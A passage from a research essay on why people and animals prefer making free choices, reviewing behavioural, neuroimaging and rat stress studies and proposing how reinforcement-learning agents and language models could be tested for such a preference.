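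### When the computer swaps the pick

In the low block of the first euro experiment, both free images paid half the time, so participants' picks had no influence on the reward. Their influence, calculated as instrumental divergence, was 0.19 bits in the medium block and 1 bit in the certain block. Yet they took the free route about equally often in all three blocks, so the average preference did not increase with control over the reward. Participants could still control which image they got, though.

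In another experiment, Munuera and colleagues weakened that control as well. The 36 adults in the follow-up had done this experiment first. Every image gave a reward 75% of the time, and on the forced route the computer picked one of two images at random. On some trials, after the participant pressed the key for one image, the red mark above it jumped to the other, and the participant got that image instead. These swaps happened on 0%, 15% or 30% of trials, depending on the block, and equally often on both routes. The researchers told participants in writing that the computer was working properly, so they wouldn't take the swaps for a fault.

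Participants' control over which image they got falls from 1 bit with no swaps to 0.39 bits with 15% swaps and 0.12 bits with 30%. I calculated these figures, which Munuera and colleagues do not report. The share of picks that went to the free option fell by only 2.4 points with 15% swaps and 5.4 points with 30%, and the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.298). If the preference above 50% had shrunk in proportion to control, it would have almost disappeared in the last block.

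Measuring control in bits may exaggerate how much control the participants felt they had lost. With 30% swaps, pressing an image's key still raised the chance of getting that image from 30% to 70%, a gain of 40 percentage points. The table compares what the preference would have been if it had followed each measure.

| Trials with a swap | Control in bits | Free picks if preference followed bits | Gain in chance of getting the image | Free picks if preference followed the gain | Actual free picks |
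|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 69% | 100 points | 69% | 69% |
| 15% | 0.39 | 57% | 70 points | 63% | 67% |
| 30% | 0.12 | 52% | 40 points | 58% | 64% |

The preference held up better than either measure predicts, but the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect of control. The margin of error runs from a slight rise to a fall almost three times as steep as the researchers' estimate, or about 15 points with 30% swaps. That range comfortably includes the 58% in the table and comes close to the 52%.

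The simplest reading is that participants mostly liked deciding for themselves. They made the decision on every free trial, even when the computer overrode it, and an override never changed their chance of a reward. This reading also fits the finding that 20 of 30 children preferred to pick from a plate of identical sweets when the experimenter's plate looked the same. It fits the monkey results less well, because most of the monkeys lost their preference for choosing the order of their tasks when the computer copied the order they liked.

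Munuera and colleagues suggest instead that participants were trying to restore control that the swaps had threatened. Their evidence is how participants chose between the two free images. After a trial without a swap, participants were more likely to pick the same image again if it had been rewarded. After a swap, they tended to repeat their original pick whether or not they had received a reward. The researchers compare this with findings that people who lose control are more likely to keep pressing buttons that do nothing.

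Participants may have ignored what happened after a swap. Someone who picks one image and gets the other learns nothing about the image they picked, so they have no reason to change their mind about it. A careful learner would still learn about the image that appeared, which participants didn't seem to do. But they could have overlooked that information without wanting to restore control.

Participants' choices between routes are also hard to explain as attempts to restore control. After a free choice, participants were as likely to take the free route again with many swaps as with none. After a forced choice, they were less likely to return to the free route as swaps became more common (p = 0.019). People who wanted to regain control should have returned more often. Munuera and colleagues interpret this drop as free choice becoming less attractive when people have less control. But if a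 persistent preference is explained as restoring control and a weaker one as losing interest in it, almost any result would support a preference for control.

A block with swaps on half the trials would give a clearer answer. The choice of key would then have no influence on which image appeared, so control would be 0 bits on both routes. A preference for control should disappear once participants notice this, but a preference for deciding should remain.

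## What brain responses to choice and control show

Researchers have also looked for the preference in the brain by recording its activity when people learn that they will get to choose. Most of this work concerns two areas. One is the striatum, where dopamine signals drive learning about what leads to reward. The other is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low at the front of the brain, which becomes more active the more people value what they are considering.

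The studies of people used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow a few seconds after cells become more active. It does not measure dopamine or the firing of cells. Each measurement covers a block of tissue about three millimetres wide, containing hundreds of thousands of cells.

Suppose a free choice is worth 0.63 and a forced one 0.5, roughly as in the euro experiment if the extra 0.13 is real. Someone who meets both equally often expects 0.565 before each trial. Under the learning rule, a cue that announces a free choice then causes a prediction error of +0.065, and a cue for a forced choice causes one of −0.065. If the two kinds of choice were worth the same, neither cue would cause an error, and a scanner should show the striatum responding to both alike.

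### Cues that announce a choice

Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, scanned people's brains as they waited to pick a card themselves or accept the computer's pick. A cue told them which it would be, and both cards had the same odds of a reward. Participants liked the cues for a choice better, and their ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, was more active when they expected to choose.

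This response isn't chosen-item bias, because the cue came before participants had picked anything. Sharot, De Martino and Dolan (2009), in *How choice reveals and shapes expected hedonic outcome*, studied that bias by scanning people before and after they chose between similarly rated options. After the choice, activity in the caudate nucleus, another part of the striatum, differed more between the chosen and rejected options than it had before.

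But participants may have thought that choosing improved their odds. Aoki, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) point out in *Social equality in the number of choice options is represented* that, unlike Leotti and Delgado, they explicitly told participants it did not. Kool cites evidence that prediction errors in the ventral striatum rise in proportion to the probability of a reward. Someone who expected to win 57% of the time by choosing and 50% otherwise should therefore have a larger striatal response to the choice cue, even if they did not value choice itself.

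Leotti and Delgado added trials in which participants could lose money in *The Value of Exercising Control Over Monetary Gains and Losses* (2014). When participants could win money, they again liked the choice cues better, and the ventral striatum responded more to them. When they could lose money, the researchers found no difference between the cues on average, but people who liked choosing more also had larger brain responses to it. In a version with only losses, as Ly and colleagues describe it, participants preferred to choose, and the striatum was more active when they expected to choose.

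The difference may depend on what each outcome is compared with. When some trials offer money and others can only lose it, a loss trial is disappointing no matter who chooses. When every trial can only lose money, avoiding a loss is the best possible outcome, so a learner that compares outcomes with its expectations will treat it as a win.

People may also keep a decision they don't look forward to making. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues report that all their participants were happier in the gain rounds than in the loss rounds, and 96% would rather have repeated the gain rounds, yet they delegated about as rarely in both. So how much people like a cue is an imperfect guide to what they will pick.

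Romaniuk, Sandu and colleagues (2019), in *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning*, repeated the 2011 experiment with 122 healthy people (median age 62). Choice cues again produced more activity in the striatum, specifically the putamen, as well as in the insula and cingulate cortex. Most participants (93%) preferred trials in which they chose. The putamen's response was weaker in people with more symptoms of depression, though none had a diagnosis.

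But Romaniuk and colleagues had changed the odds to model learning. The yellow card now paid 80% of the time and the blue one 20%. On forced trials the computer copied the participant's own picks from three trials earlier. This should have kept the rewards similar, but the typical participant earned only 62% as many points on forced trials as on free ones. Someone with that ratio and the median total of 3,500 points would have won on about 65% of free trials and 41% of forced ones. The choice cue therefore predicted more reward as well as a choice. The researchers adjusted their analysis for each person's difference in points, but this may not have removed the effect of the better odds.

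Ang and Pizzagalli (2019) point out in *Understanding Personal Control and the Brain Reward System for Psychopathology* that if one card is better, the striatum may be responding to expected reward. But if the cards are equally good, picking one has no effect on the reward, so participants may feel that they have no control.

With the coloured tokens that Mistry and Liljeholm used, actions can have different outcomes that are worth the same. A cue could signal either a room whose machines give different colours or a room whose machines give the same colours, with every token worth the same. A larger striatal response to the cue for different colours could not then come from a difference in expected money, although it might come from a liking for variety.

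### More options, and the price of control

Aoki and colleagues tested whether the striatum responds more as the number of options grows. They scanned 20 students in Japan while each played a card game alongside a second player who was secretly working with the researchers. On each trial, the student could pick from one, two or four cards, and the number available to the second player varied independently. Two of the four cards always paid 1,000 yen and the others nothing, so the chance of winning was 50% however many cards the student could pick from. The researchers told the students this and checked that they understood.

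The ventral striatum responded more strongly to the opening cue when the student could pick from more cards (t(19) = 4.43, p < 0.001). The average effect was large, at about one standard deviation of the effect across students. With only 20 students, though, the true average could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times that size.

The response was about as strong in the last of the three sessions as in the first, which is evidence against a learned expectation that fades quickly. The students met each number of options 12 times per session, so at a learning rate of 0.1, any extra value brought in from ordinary life would have averaged only 8% as much in the last session as in the first. At a rate of 0.001, it would have fallen by about 2%, too little to detect with 20 people. The learned view therefore has the same problem here as in the behavioural experiments.

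The experiment also gives some evidence about maximisation bias, which arises when a learner mistakes luck for a difference between options. After the scan, ten students rated all four card positions as equally likely to pay, yet their striatum responded to the number of options at least as strongly as the other students' did. Students whose ratings varied more did not have significantly larger responses (r = 0.26), but with this sample the true correlation could be from about −0.2 to 0.6.

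Striatal activity rose when the students had more options, but they didn't report significantly more pleasant feelings, partly because they differed so much from one another. Their feelings were more positive when both players had similar numbers of options. The vmPFC was also more active then, but its activity didn't rise with the number of options the students themselves had. Greater striatal activity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people enjoy having more options, even if it shows that the brain distinguishes between one option and four.

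In other experiments, the items differed, so having more options had real value. Fujiwara, Usui and colleagues (2013), in *Value of freedom to choose encoded by the human brain*, asked people to choose between an amount of money and the chance to pick later from a set of everyday items. People placed a higher monetary value on larger sets, and some valued these sets more than the better chance of getting a preferred item could justify. Activity in the middle of the striatum rose with the value of the opportunity to choose, and the same area responded to the value of the items themselves.

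The dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum, was more active when participants had more items to choose from, especially in people who overvalued choosing. Its activity didn't depend on the value of the items. Fujiwara and colleagues interpret this as a specific response to the freedom that choosing provides. But the area also helps to control habitual actions, so its activity may reflect preparation for a choice among several such actions.

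Adding options can raise or lower activity in the striatum. In *Choice overload reduces neural signatures of choice set value*, people chose from 6, 12 or 24 items. Activity in the striatum and the anterior cingulate cortex was highest with 12, which participants thought was about right, and lower with 6 or 24.

In *Corticostriatal Circuits Encode the Subjective Value of Perceived Control*, Wang and Delgado (2019) measured the value of control in money. Participants repeatedly chose between a game that gave them control and one that did not. The researchers varied the expected winnings of both games until participants chose each equally often. The difference in expected winnings at that point was the value of control. Control raised the value of a game by 30%, so a game that paid $1 on average with control was about as attractive as one that paid $1.30 without it. The ventral striatum responded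 when participants were offered a game with control, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with the increase in value.

The premium that Wang and Delgado found is high compared with the 17% at which participants in the euro experiment became indifferent, or the 4% to 5% that people would pay to pick between equally good lotteries. Overconfidence may explain part of it. In the delegation experiment with the shapes, participants put their chance of success at 57% when it was 50%. Overconfidence of that size would make a game with control seem 14% more valuable, about half of the premium.

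Pride may also help explain the preference for choice. In *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics*, 50 people played a more controllable and a less controllable version of a task. They felt prouder after winning than after not winning in both versions, but the difference was larger when they had more control. Someone who expects to feel proud of a win has a reason to want control, even when the money is the same. But this kind of pride depends on a win that people can credit to themselves, and the certain-reward block of the euro experiment hardly offered one.

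### Shocks that a rat can stop

The clearest evidence that the brain detects control comes from experiments on stress. In early work on learned helplessness, dogs that had received inescapable shocks later failed to learn to escape other shocks by crossing a barrier. Later researchers tested rats in pairs. One rat could end each shock for both of them by turning a wheel, while its partner's wheel did nothing, so the two got identical shocks but only one had control. Afterwards, the rat without control froze more and was worse at learning to escape, while the other behaved much like a rat that had received no shocks.

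Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, explain how researchers found the brain area that detects control. Shocks that a rat can't stop strongly activate the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that releases serotonin. But this nucleus has only about 30,000 neurons in a rat, and it doesn't receive the movement and touch signals needed to detect whether turning a wheel had stopped the shock, so some other area had to detect control. Almost all of the nucleus's direct input from the cortex comes from the medial prefrontal cortex, which inhibits it.

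According to the review *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, Amat and colleagues tested in 2005 whether the ventral part of the medial prefrontal cortex was responsible by silencing it with the drug muscimol. They compared rats that could end the shocks, rats that couldn't and rats that stayed in their home cages. They measured serotonin in the dorsal raphe nucleus and later tested how well the rats escaped. With the area silenced, rats that could end the shocks reacted as if they couldn't.

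When an animal can control a shock, its prefrontal cortex prevents the usual reaction, but the brain still signals that something bad is happening. *Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit Is Critical* showed that in male rats, the lateral habenula, a small area that excites the dorsal raphe nucleus, is as active during shocks the rats can stop as during shocks they can't.

These findings led Maier and Seligman to revise their theory in 2016. They had proposed that an animal becomes passive because it learns that nothing it does makes a difference. In the revised version, passivity and fear are the unlearned reaction to prolonged harm, and the animal learns that it has control. This learning can have lasting effects. *Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience* reviews evidence that one experience of control changes the prefrontal connections in male rodents, so that they react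 less to later shocks, even in another place and when they can't stop them. The protection depends on sex. According to *Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns*, which studied female rats, it occurs in males.

Control also affects how people respond to threats. *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas* reports smaller responses in those areas when people had control over a stressor. Ly and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had been able to escape shocks lost their fear of a signal more quickly, once it stopped predicting pain, than people who had received the same number of shocks without escape.

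These results don't show that control is a reward. The rats never choose between a shock they can stop and an identical one they can't, and the researchers measure serotonin, freezing and later escape. The brain can detect and react to something that the animal doesn't find attractive. At high altitude, for example, the body detects low oxygen and makes more red blood cells, but that isn't evidence that people like being there. Turning the wheel also ends the rat's pain, whereas a free choice between two equally rewarded keys has no such use.

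The results also do not favour an evolved preference over a learned one. Rats probably inherit the prefrontal circuit, but it protects them only after they have learned that their own action ends the shock, and that experience changes the circuit lastingly. The revised theory gives learning a larger role, since it holds that animals have to learn that they have control.

Ly and colleagues report that dopamine rises in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, when rodents can control shocks, and falls during prolonged shocks that they can't control. But the rodents with control were also working to escape, and dopamine in the striatum supports effort as well as reward. The rise could come from having control, from the effort of escaping or from succeeding.

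### From activity to reward

A similar problem affects the human studies. Reasoning from activity back to a mental state is risky when many states produce the same activity, and Bayes' rule shows how risky:

P(reward | activity) = P(activity | reward) × P(reward) / P(activity)

Striatal activity is stronger evidence that a task is rewarding if the striatum rarely responds to unrewarding tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the tasks a researcher might run are rewarding, and that the striatum responds to 80% of the rewarding tasks and 40% of the others. Activity would then raise the probability that a task is rewarding from 50% to 67%. If the striatum responded to only 10% of the others, activity would raise the probability to 89%.

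The striatum responds to the prospect of effort as well as reward. In *Overlapping Neural Systems Represent Cognitive Effort and Reward Anticipation*, cues for a larger reward activated the left caudate nucleus and two parts of the cingulate cortex. Cues for a harder task activated the striatum on both sides, along with the insula, the supplementary motor area and many other regions. Romaniuk and colleagues' choice cues activated the putamen on both sides, the insula and a region that included the supplementary motor area. This pattern looks more like the response to effort than to reward. Choosing takes more thought than following an instruction, especially when one card is better. Arousal, attention and preparing to move could have similar effects.

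Aoki and colleagues partly addressed this with a separate task, in which the same students saw cues for different amounts of money and had to press a button quickly to win it. They then measured the response to the number of options only in the part of the striatum that had responded most to those cues. This links the response to money, but a cue for a larger prize also makes people try harder, so that part of the striatum might respond to readiness to act. The choice-overload experiment counts against effort as the whole explanation, because picking from 24 items should take the most effort, yet the striatum was less active for 24 than for 12.

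The striatum may also respond to the link between actions and outcomes. According to *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, activity in the human medial prefrontal cortex and the front of the caudate nucleus rises the more outcomes depend on people's actions, and the caudate can respond even when people only imagine they are causing the outcome. A cue that signals a choice may activate these areas because people expect to act, whether or not they find acting rewarding.

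The idea of a value signal is itself in doubt. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024), in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, found that striatal activity depends on how a person compares options. Some people seem to weigh each option as a whole, and others to compare options one feature at a time, such as the amounts and then the delays. If so, the same striatal response need not mean the same thing in two people.

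However, participants in several of these studies also said they preferred to choose, or gave up money for control, and the brain activity appeared in areas that respond to money. Together, these results make it likely that many people value having a choice, but they don't show why.

People learn to want money, while the appeal of sexual images depends much less on learning. In *Erotic cue exposure increases neural reward responses without modulating temporal discounting*, activity in the vmPFC and the striatum rose with how much people valued sums of money they would receive later. Erotic pictures also increased activity in reward areas below the cortex. If both kinds of reward activate the reward system, its response to choice can't show whether choice is a learned reward or a largely unlearned one.

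### What recordings of dopamine could separate

The brain's response to the outcome of a choice is more useful than its response to the cue for telling the explanations apart, because they differ in which outcomes should be surprising. Romaniuk and colleagues found that the insula, the cingulate cortex and the substantia nigra, which contains dopamine cells, were more active when participants saw the outcome of their own pick than when they saw the outcome of the computer's. The proposal that people learn more from their own good outcomes predicts a larger response specifically to wins after free choices. The researchers report only one area where the effect of choosing depended on winning. It was in the right frontal cortex and was more active when a participant's own pick failed.

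That is weak evidence against unequal learning, because small midbrain areas are hard to image and the researchers suspect that the 80:20 odds made the task too easy for some people. An increase for all outcomes, good and bad, might mean only that people pay more attention to the results of their own choices.

Dopamine recordings in animals would be more precise, since they can follow the signal within a fraction of a second. Suppose each route gives a reward half the time, and a forced choice is worth 0.5. After a forced choice, a reward then causes a prediction error of +0.5, and no reward causes an error of −0.5. The table gives the signals after a free choice under three explanations, using the values from earlier examples. It assumes that any extra learning from good outcomes comes from a stronger dopamine signal, as in the circuit that Cockburn and colleagues proposed.

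| Why the free route is attractive | Extra value of the free cue | Signal after a reward | Signal after no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old expectation that fades very slowly | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| A lasting reward for choosing | 0.13 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Double learning from one's own good outcomes | 0.17 | +0.67 | −0.67 |

All three explanations predict a larger response to the cue for a free choice, and brain imaging studies have found this. Their predictions differ for the response to the outcome. An animal with an old expectation of better rewards would get, on average, 0.25 less than it expected after every free choice, and its dopamine signal should reflect this shortfall for as long as the preference lasts. An animal that finds choosing rewarding in itself has already learned to expect that extra reward, so its signals after an outcome should be the same for free and forced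 choices. With double learning, a win after a free choice should produce a larger signal than a win after a forced one.

Dips in dopamine are harder to read than bursts because the cells fire slowly at rest, so their firing has little room to fall. The size of the response to wins is therefore the best measure. It should be smaller after free choices than after forced ones if an old expectation explains the preference, the same if a lasting reward explains it, and larger if double learning does.

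Recordings from adult animals still couldn't show whether a lasting reward for choosing had evolved. Researchers would have to record from animals raised with only forced choices, as in the experiment with chicks described earlier. They would also have to keep recording until a second lit key was as familiar as the first, because dopamine cells respond to new things too, and a strong response to the first free choice might only reflect the newness of the second key.

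## What each view predicts for trained agents

Researchers can't raise an animal without giving it any useful choices, but they can control everything that happens to an artificial agent. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in a simulated world, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more. Most such agents are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, and developers usually fix them afterwards, so the agent uses the same weights in each separate task, or episode.

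The predictions below are inferences from explanations of the preference in animals, because no published experiment seems to have offered a trained agent a free and a forced route with equal rewards.

### If options paid in training

If the preference is learned, an agent should have it only if options were useful in its training world. Options may be useful less often there than in an animal's life. An animal needs water at one moment and food at another, while a program that gets one point per coin is always rewarded for the same thing. Once it has found the best option, it gains nothing from having others unless the coins move or the rules change.

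Extra options can also make an agent do worse. *The Paradox of Choice* explains that many learning methods must estimate the value of every option before picking one, and errors in these estimates can affect some options more than others. If an agent plans ahead, each extra option also adds to the number of possible futures to search. *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes* (2022) simulated agents that gave extra weight to bad outcomes. With only a few slot machines, this helped them abandon a machine soon after it stopped paying. With many machines, they spent too long testing and sometimes failed to settle on one in time. An agent trained where extra options reduce its reward should learn to prefer the forced route.

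How far a learned preference spreads depends on which situations the network treats as similar. The simplest case is a learner that describes a room by a list of features x, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and adds up one weight per feature to get the room's value V(x). When a reward r in room x corrects the weights, the value of another room x′ changes too:

change in V(x′) = a(r − V(x)) × (number of features that x and x′ share)

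Suppose a room with two working levers, green walls and round handles is worth an extra 0.25. A learner trained only in this room will credit each feature with an equal share, 0.083, so it will expect an extra 0.083 in a blue room with two working levers and square handles. If the walls and handles had varied at random in training and only the two working levers had gone with higher reward, the learner would expect the full 0.25 in any new room with two working levers. Deep networks form their own features, so nobody can count them in advance, but a general preference for options probably requires varied training in which having options consistently led to higher reward.

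Once developers fix the weights, the learning rate is zero, so the preference can't fade by extinction, however long the rewards stay equal. The agent may still adapt within an episode if its network receives a record of its earlier actions and rewards. Suppose training has taught it to expect a reward on 75% of visits to free rooms and 50% of visits to forced ones, and it gives each expectation the weight of ten visits. After 20 visits to each room, half of them rewarded, its estimate for the free room is (7.5 + 10) / (10 + 20), or 0.58, while its estimate for the forced room is still 0.50. The extra value of the free room has fallen from 0.25 to 0.08. The next episode starts with a blank record, so the extra value returns to 0.25. A preference that fades during every episode and returns in the next would be good evidence that the weights store a learned expectation.

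Some language models may not adapt even within an episode. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, gave four models a rule in the prompt and found all of them to some degree insensitive to the consequences of their actions. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 were almost completely rigid, while Claude Opus 4.5 remained flexible. A model whose prompt recommends choosing for itself might therefore keep doing so after that behavior is no longer rewarded.

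### If something rewards control

If evolution made control rewarding to animals, ordinary training shouldn't make it rewarding to agents, because nothing in the training selects for it. A designer could add a reward for control. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) introduced a method that rewards an agent for finding as many distinct ways as possible to affect its world, an idea close to empowerment. The agent can pursue an ordinary reward at the same time. Such an agent should prefer a room with two levers that do different things to a room with one lever, even if both rooms give the same ordinary reward. A second lever that does the same thing as the first should not make a room more attractive.

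Designers may also build in a liking for options by accident. Some algorithms, such as soft Q-learning, add a reward for unpredictable actions, so that the agent keeps exploring. If a room has n actions that each bring an expected reward of Q, the agent does best to pick among them at random, and the room's value is:

value of room = Q + τ ln n

where τ sets the size of the exploration reward. With τ at 0.1, a room with two equally good levers is worth 0.07 more than a room with one, and a room with four is worth 0.14 more. This agent would prefer a free choice for as long as the reward lasted, and it would prefer more levers even if they all did the same thing.

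Just as the simulated search over reward functions found a penalty for thirst, an outer search could also find a reward for control, but only if the candidates included one. Developers run a weak version of this search when they train several models and release the one that scores best. This would favour a liking for options only if models with that liking tended to score higher.

The learned and evolved views are hard to tell apart in an agent with fixed weights. Training gives the agent the tendencies it starts every episode with, much as evolution gives an animal the tendencies it is born with. The agent loses what it picks up during an episode when the episode ends. A preference learned in training would therefore behave like a high starting value that evolution built into an animal.

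### If the learning rule inflates free choices

The by-product view predicts that the preference depends on the learning algorithm, even if having options never led to more reward. Q-learning values a room by the highest estimate among its options, so it should overvalue rooms with several options. Double Q-learning, a common correction, uses one set of estimates to pick the option that looks best and a second set to value it, so a lucky run in one set doesn't raise the room's value.

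The correction can create the opposite bias, a preference for the forced room. Suppose the levers in the free room pay 60% and 50% of the time, the forced lever pays 60%, and each set of estimates rests on 25 tries per lever. The higher of the two estimates for the free room averages about 0.62, so a Q-learner slightly prefers that room. The corrected learner mistakes the worse lever for the better one about 24% of the time, so it values the free room at about 0.58 (0.76 × 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.5) and slightly prefers the forced room.

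Developers often train agents, including language models, with policy-gradient methods instead. These methods make an action more likely if it brought more reward than the agent's current behaviour brings on average. They don't take the highest of several estimates, so maximisation bias should be weak or absent. But according to *The Paradox of Choice* (2022), they still rely on value estimates during training, so the errors in those estimates remain but are hidden.

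If unequal learning rates explain the preference, a trained agent should show it only if it learns differently from free choices than from forced ones. Standard Q-learning treats both the same, so a programmer would have to add the difference, or it would have to emerge from training.

### If a language model copies people

Language models could also get the preference from human text, which they learn to predict before developers train them by reward. People often write about wanting to decide for themselves, so a model could reproduce the preference even if having options had never benefited it.

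If trained agents prefer free choices because they copy people, the preference should already appear in a model that has only learned to predict text. It should also vary with the character the model is writing as, so a model playing a tired traveller might let the waiter order. And it should match what the model has read about people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) used a method that could test this. It gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 prompts saying that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth exactly the same but that people preferred one of them, and it varied which one. A similar prompt could describe a town where everybody likes others to choose for them. If the model then stopped preferring free choices, copying would be the likely explanation.

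Later training may remove preferences that a model has copied from human text. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), people picked the option that favoured autonomy in 54% of low-stakes scenarios and 46% of high-stakes ones. Models from three of the newest families never picked it in about 80 trials each at either level, though several older models were closer to people. The result shows that a model trained on human text need not share human preferences, but it is weak evidence about a preference for choice, because the scenarios appear to concern respect for autonomy rather than how many options the model itself has.

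### An experiment with two doors

An experiment in a small simulated world could distinguish between these explanations. On each trial, an agent faces two marked doors, each leading to a room with two levers, and pulls one lever. Both levers work in the room behind the free door, but the computer locks one of them in the room behind the forced door. The colours and positions of the levers change at random, so the agent can't favour a location. The computer picks the door on half of the training trials, so every agent learns about both rooms.

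The agents differ in their training history:

- **Options pay.** One lever in each room pays 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the agent can learn to recognise the better one. The computer unlocks a lever at random in the forced room, so a good chooser earns 0.75 there when free and 0.5 when forced.
- **Options make no difference.** Every lever pays half the time.
- **Options cost.** Both free levers pay half the time, while the computer always unlocks a forced lever that pays 75% of the time.

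They also differ in their update rule. The corrected rule uses double estimates and one learning rate. The biased rule takes the highest estimate and, after the agent's own picks, learns twice as fast from good surprises as from bad ones. Another group represents the evolved view. It uses the corrected rule but receives an extra reward of 0.13 for every free choice, the size of the free-choice bonus estimated for people.

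After training, the researchers make the rewards behind the two doors equal and let the agents choose. Some agents have fixed weights and no record of earlier trials, so they can't adapt. Others keep learning, and the computer still occasionally sends them through each door. The table shows how much more the free door should be worth than the forced one. For the biased rule, the table counts only the effect of unequal learning rates. Taking the highest estimate would add a little to the difference where the free levers give rewards equally often.

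| Test | Corrected rule | Biased rule | Corrected rule with a reward for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning off, options paid in training | +0.25 | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Learning off, options made no difference | 0 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Learning off, options cost | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Learning on for a long time, every lever pays half the time | 0 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Learning on for a long time, every lever always pays | 0 | 0 | +0.13 |

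If the preference comes only from training history, it should follow that history whichever update rule the agent uses, and disappear when learning continues. If it is a by-product of a biased update rule, agents with that rule should prefer the free door even after a history in which having options made no difference, and should regain the preference after a history in which having options reduced their reward. They should lose it when every lever always gives a reward. If the preference evolved, only agents with a reward for choosing should keep it in every test with learning on.

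These values assume a learner that stores a separate value for each door and lever. A network would give rougher numbers, so the researchers would need to train many copies from different random starting weights. They could also test the agents in rooms with new walls and levers to see how far the preference generalizes. If agents with the biased rule preferred the free door, a further run could switch off the unequal learning rates while still using the highest estimate, to find out which of the two caused the preference.

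### Tests that come close

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 has had an agent or a language model choose between free and forced options at equal reward. The closest may be in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour in tests. Anthropic offered the model pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. The model preferred open invitations, such as "Do anything you like", to tasks with specific instructions. Anthropic suggests this may mean that the model values autonomy.

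An open invitation has option value because it lets the model do any of the other tasks, including the one it likes best. The model also showed a trend towards easier tasks, and an open invitation is hard to get wrong. A fairer test would let the model either choose between two tasks itself or take the one a computer chooses, with the computer copying the model's usual choices, as Perdue and colleagues did with monkeys.

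A model's preference for free writing may also have little to do with choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform them. The models preferred tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write when left to write freely. An invitation to write anything is such a task.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar test of Claude Mythos Preview with 3,600 tasks, which another language model scored for qualities such as difficulty and agency. Mythos Preview was the only model tested that significantly preferred tasks with higher agency scores. But its preferences also rose more steeply with difficulty than those of earlier models, and the harder tasks tended to be more novel and complex. Tasks that leave a lot to the model are often hard and novel too, so difficulty or novelty could explain the correlation with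 agency.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, measured persistence instead. They told models to send a small amount of bitcoin using a payment tool that always returned an error. In most conditions the researchers named the recipient, and in one the model could choose. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried most often when they could choose, more often than when they were assigned the same recipients. In 68% of its free-choice runs, Gemini was still trying at the 300-turn limit. For GPT-5.5, the free-choice condition ranked only ninth of 15 in persistence.

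Betley and colleagues conclude that having the choice increased persistence in the two models. This is the best sign so far that choosing changes how language models behave when the outcome is similar, though they describe the experiment as exploratory. A model that can choose may also make more attempts because it can try a second recipient when the first payment fails. Working harder for a chosen option also doesn't show that a model prefers to have a choice.

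### Learning from one's own picks

Language models can learn a task from the record in their prompt without changing their weights. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, used this to study how Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, learned about simulated slot machines. In each prompt, they listed the payouts from earlier plays and asked which machine to play next. They then fitted learning rates to the model's choices. Over 50 games of 96 plays, the rate averaged 0.87 for outcomes that were better than expected and 0.10 for worse ones. People also learn more from better-than-expected outcomes, but the bias is weaker.

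In another game, the prompt also reported plays by "someone else". The fitted learning rates for the model's own plays were 0.35 after good surprises and 0.08 after bad ones. A single rate best fitted the other player's plays, so the bias disappeared when the prompt implied no agency. Chambon and colleagues found the same difference in people. However, the method for comparing fits penalises extra rates, so it could have missed a small bias. The other player's points also didn't count towards the model's total, so the two kinds of play differed in more than who chose.

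If the model's expectations followed these rates, its estimate of how often a machine wins would settle around 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.08), or 81%, for a machine that wins half the time. The model should then strongly prefer a free choice between two such machines to a forced one. Schubert and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

Researchers also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to play these games from scratch. The odds changed in every episode, and the networks were trained only to earn as much as possible. With their weights fixed after training, they earned more than Claude or people. They also had the same lopsided learning rates for their own plays, but not for forced ones, although no one had built unequal rates into them. This supports the idea that lopsided learning is useful and could produce a liking for choice as a side effect.

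However, the networks may not overvalue their own picks. An ideal learner with no prior knowledge of a machine estimates its chance of paying as (wins + 1) / (plays + 2). One win raises this estimate from 0.5 to 0.67 and one loss lowers it to 0.33, so wins and losses count equally. Networks trained this way can come close to ideal play, yet the researchers still fitted unequal learning rates. Those rates may reflect how the networks pick machines, for example by trying a machine again after a loss, rather than how they estimate its value. In that case, no inflated value would make a free route attractive. Schubert and colleagues accept that another process could explain the fitted rates.

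### GPT-4o and "free choice"

People who write an essay against their own views often shift towards what they wrote, especially if they believe they chose to write it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o does the same. In 900 conversations, the model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution. In half of them, the prompt ordered the essay. In the others, it said the model could choose freely between the two Putin essays but that one kind would be more useful. The researchers then asked the model to ignore the essay and rate Putin on four questions.

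| Essay | Average rating of Putin, essay ordered | Average rating of Putin, "free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
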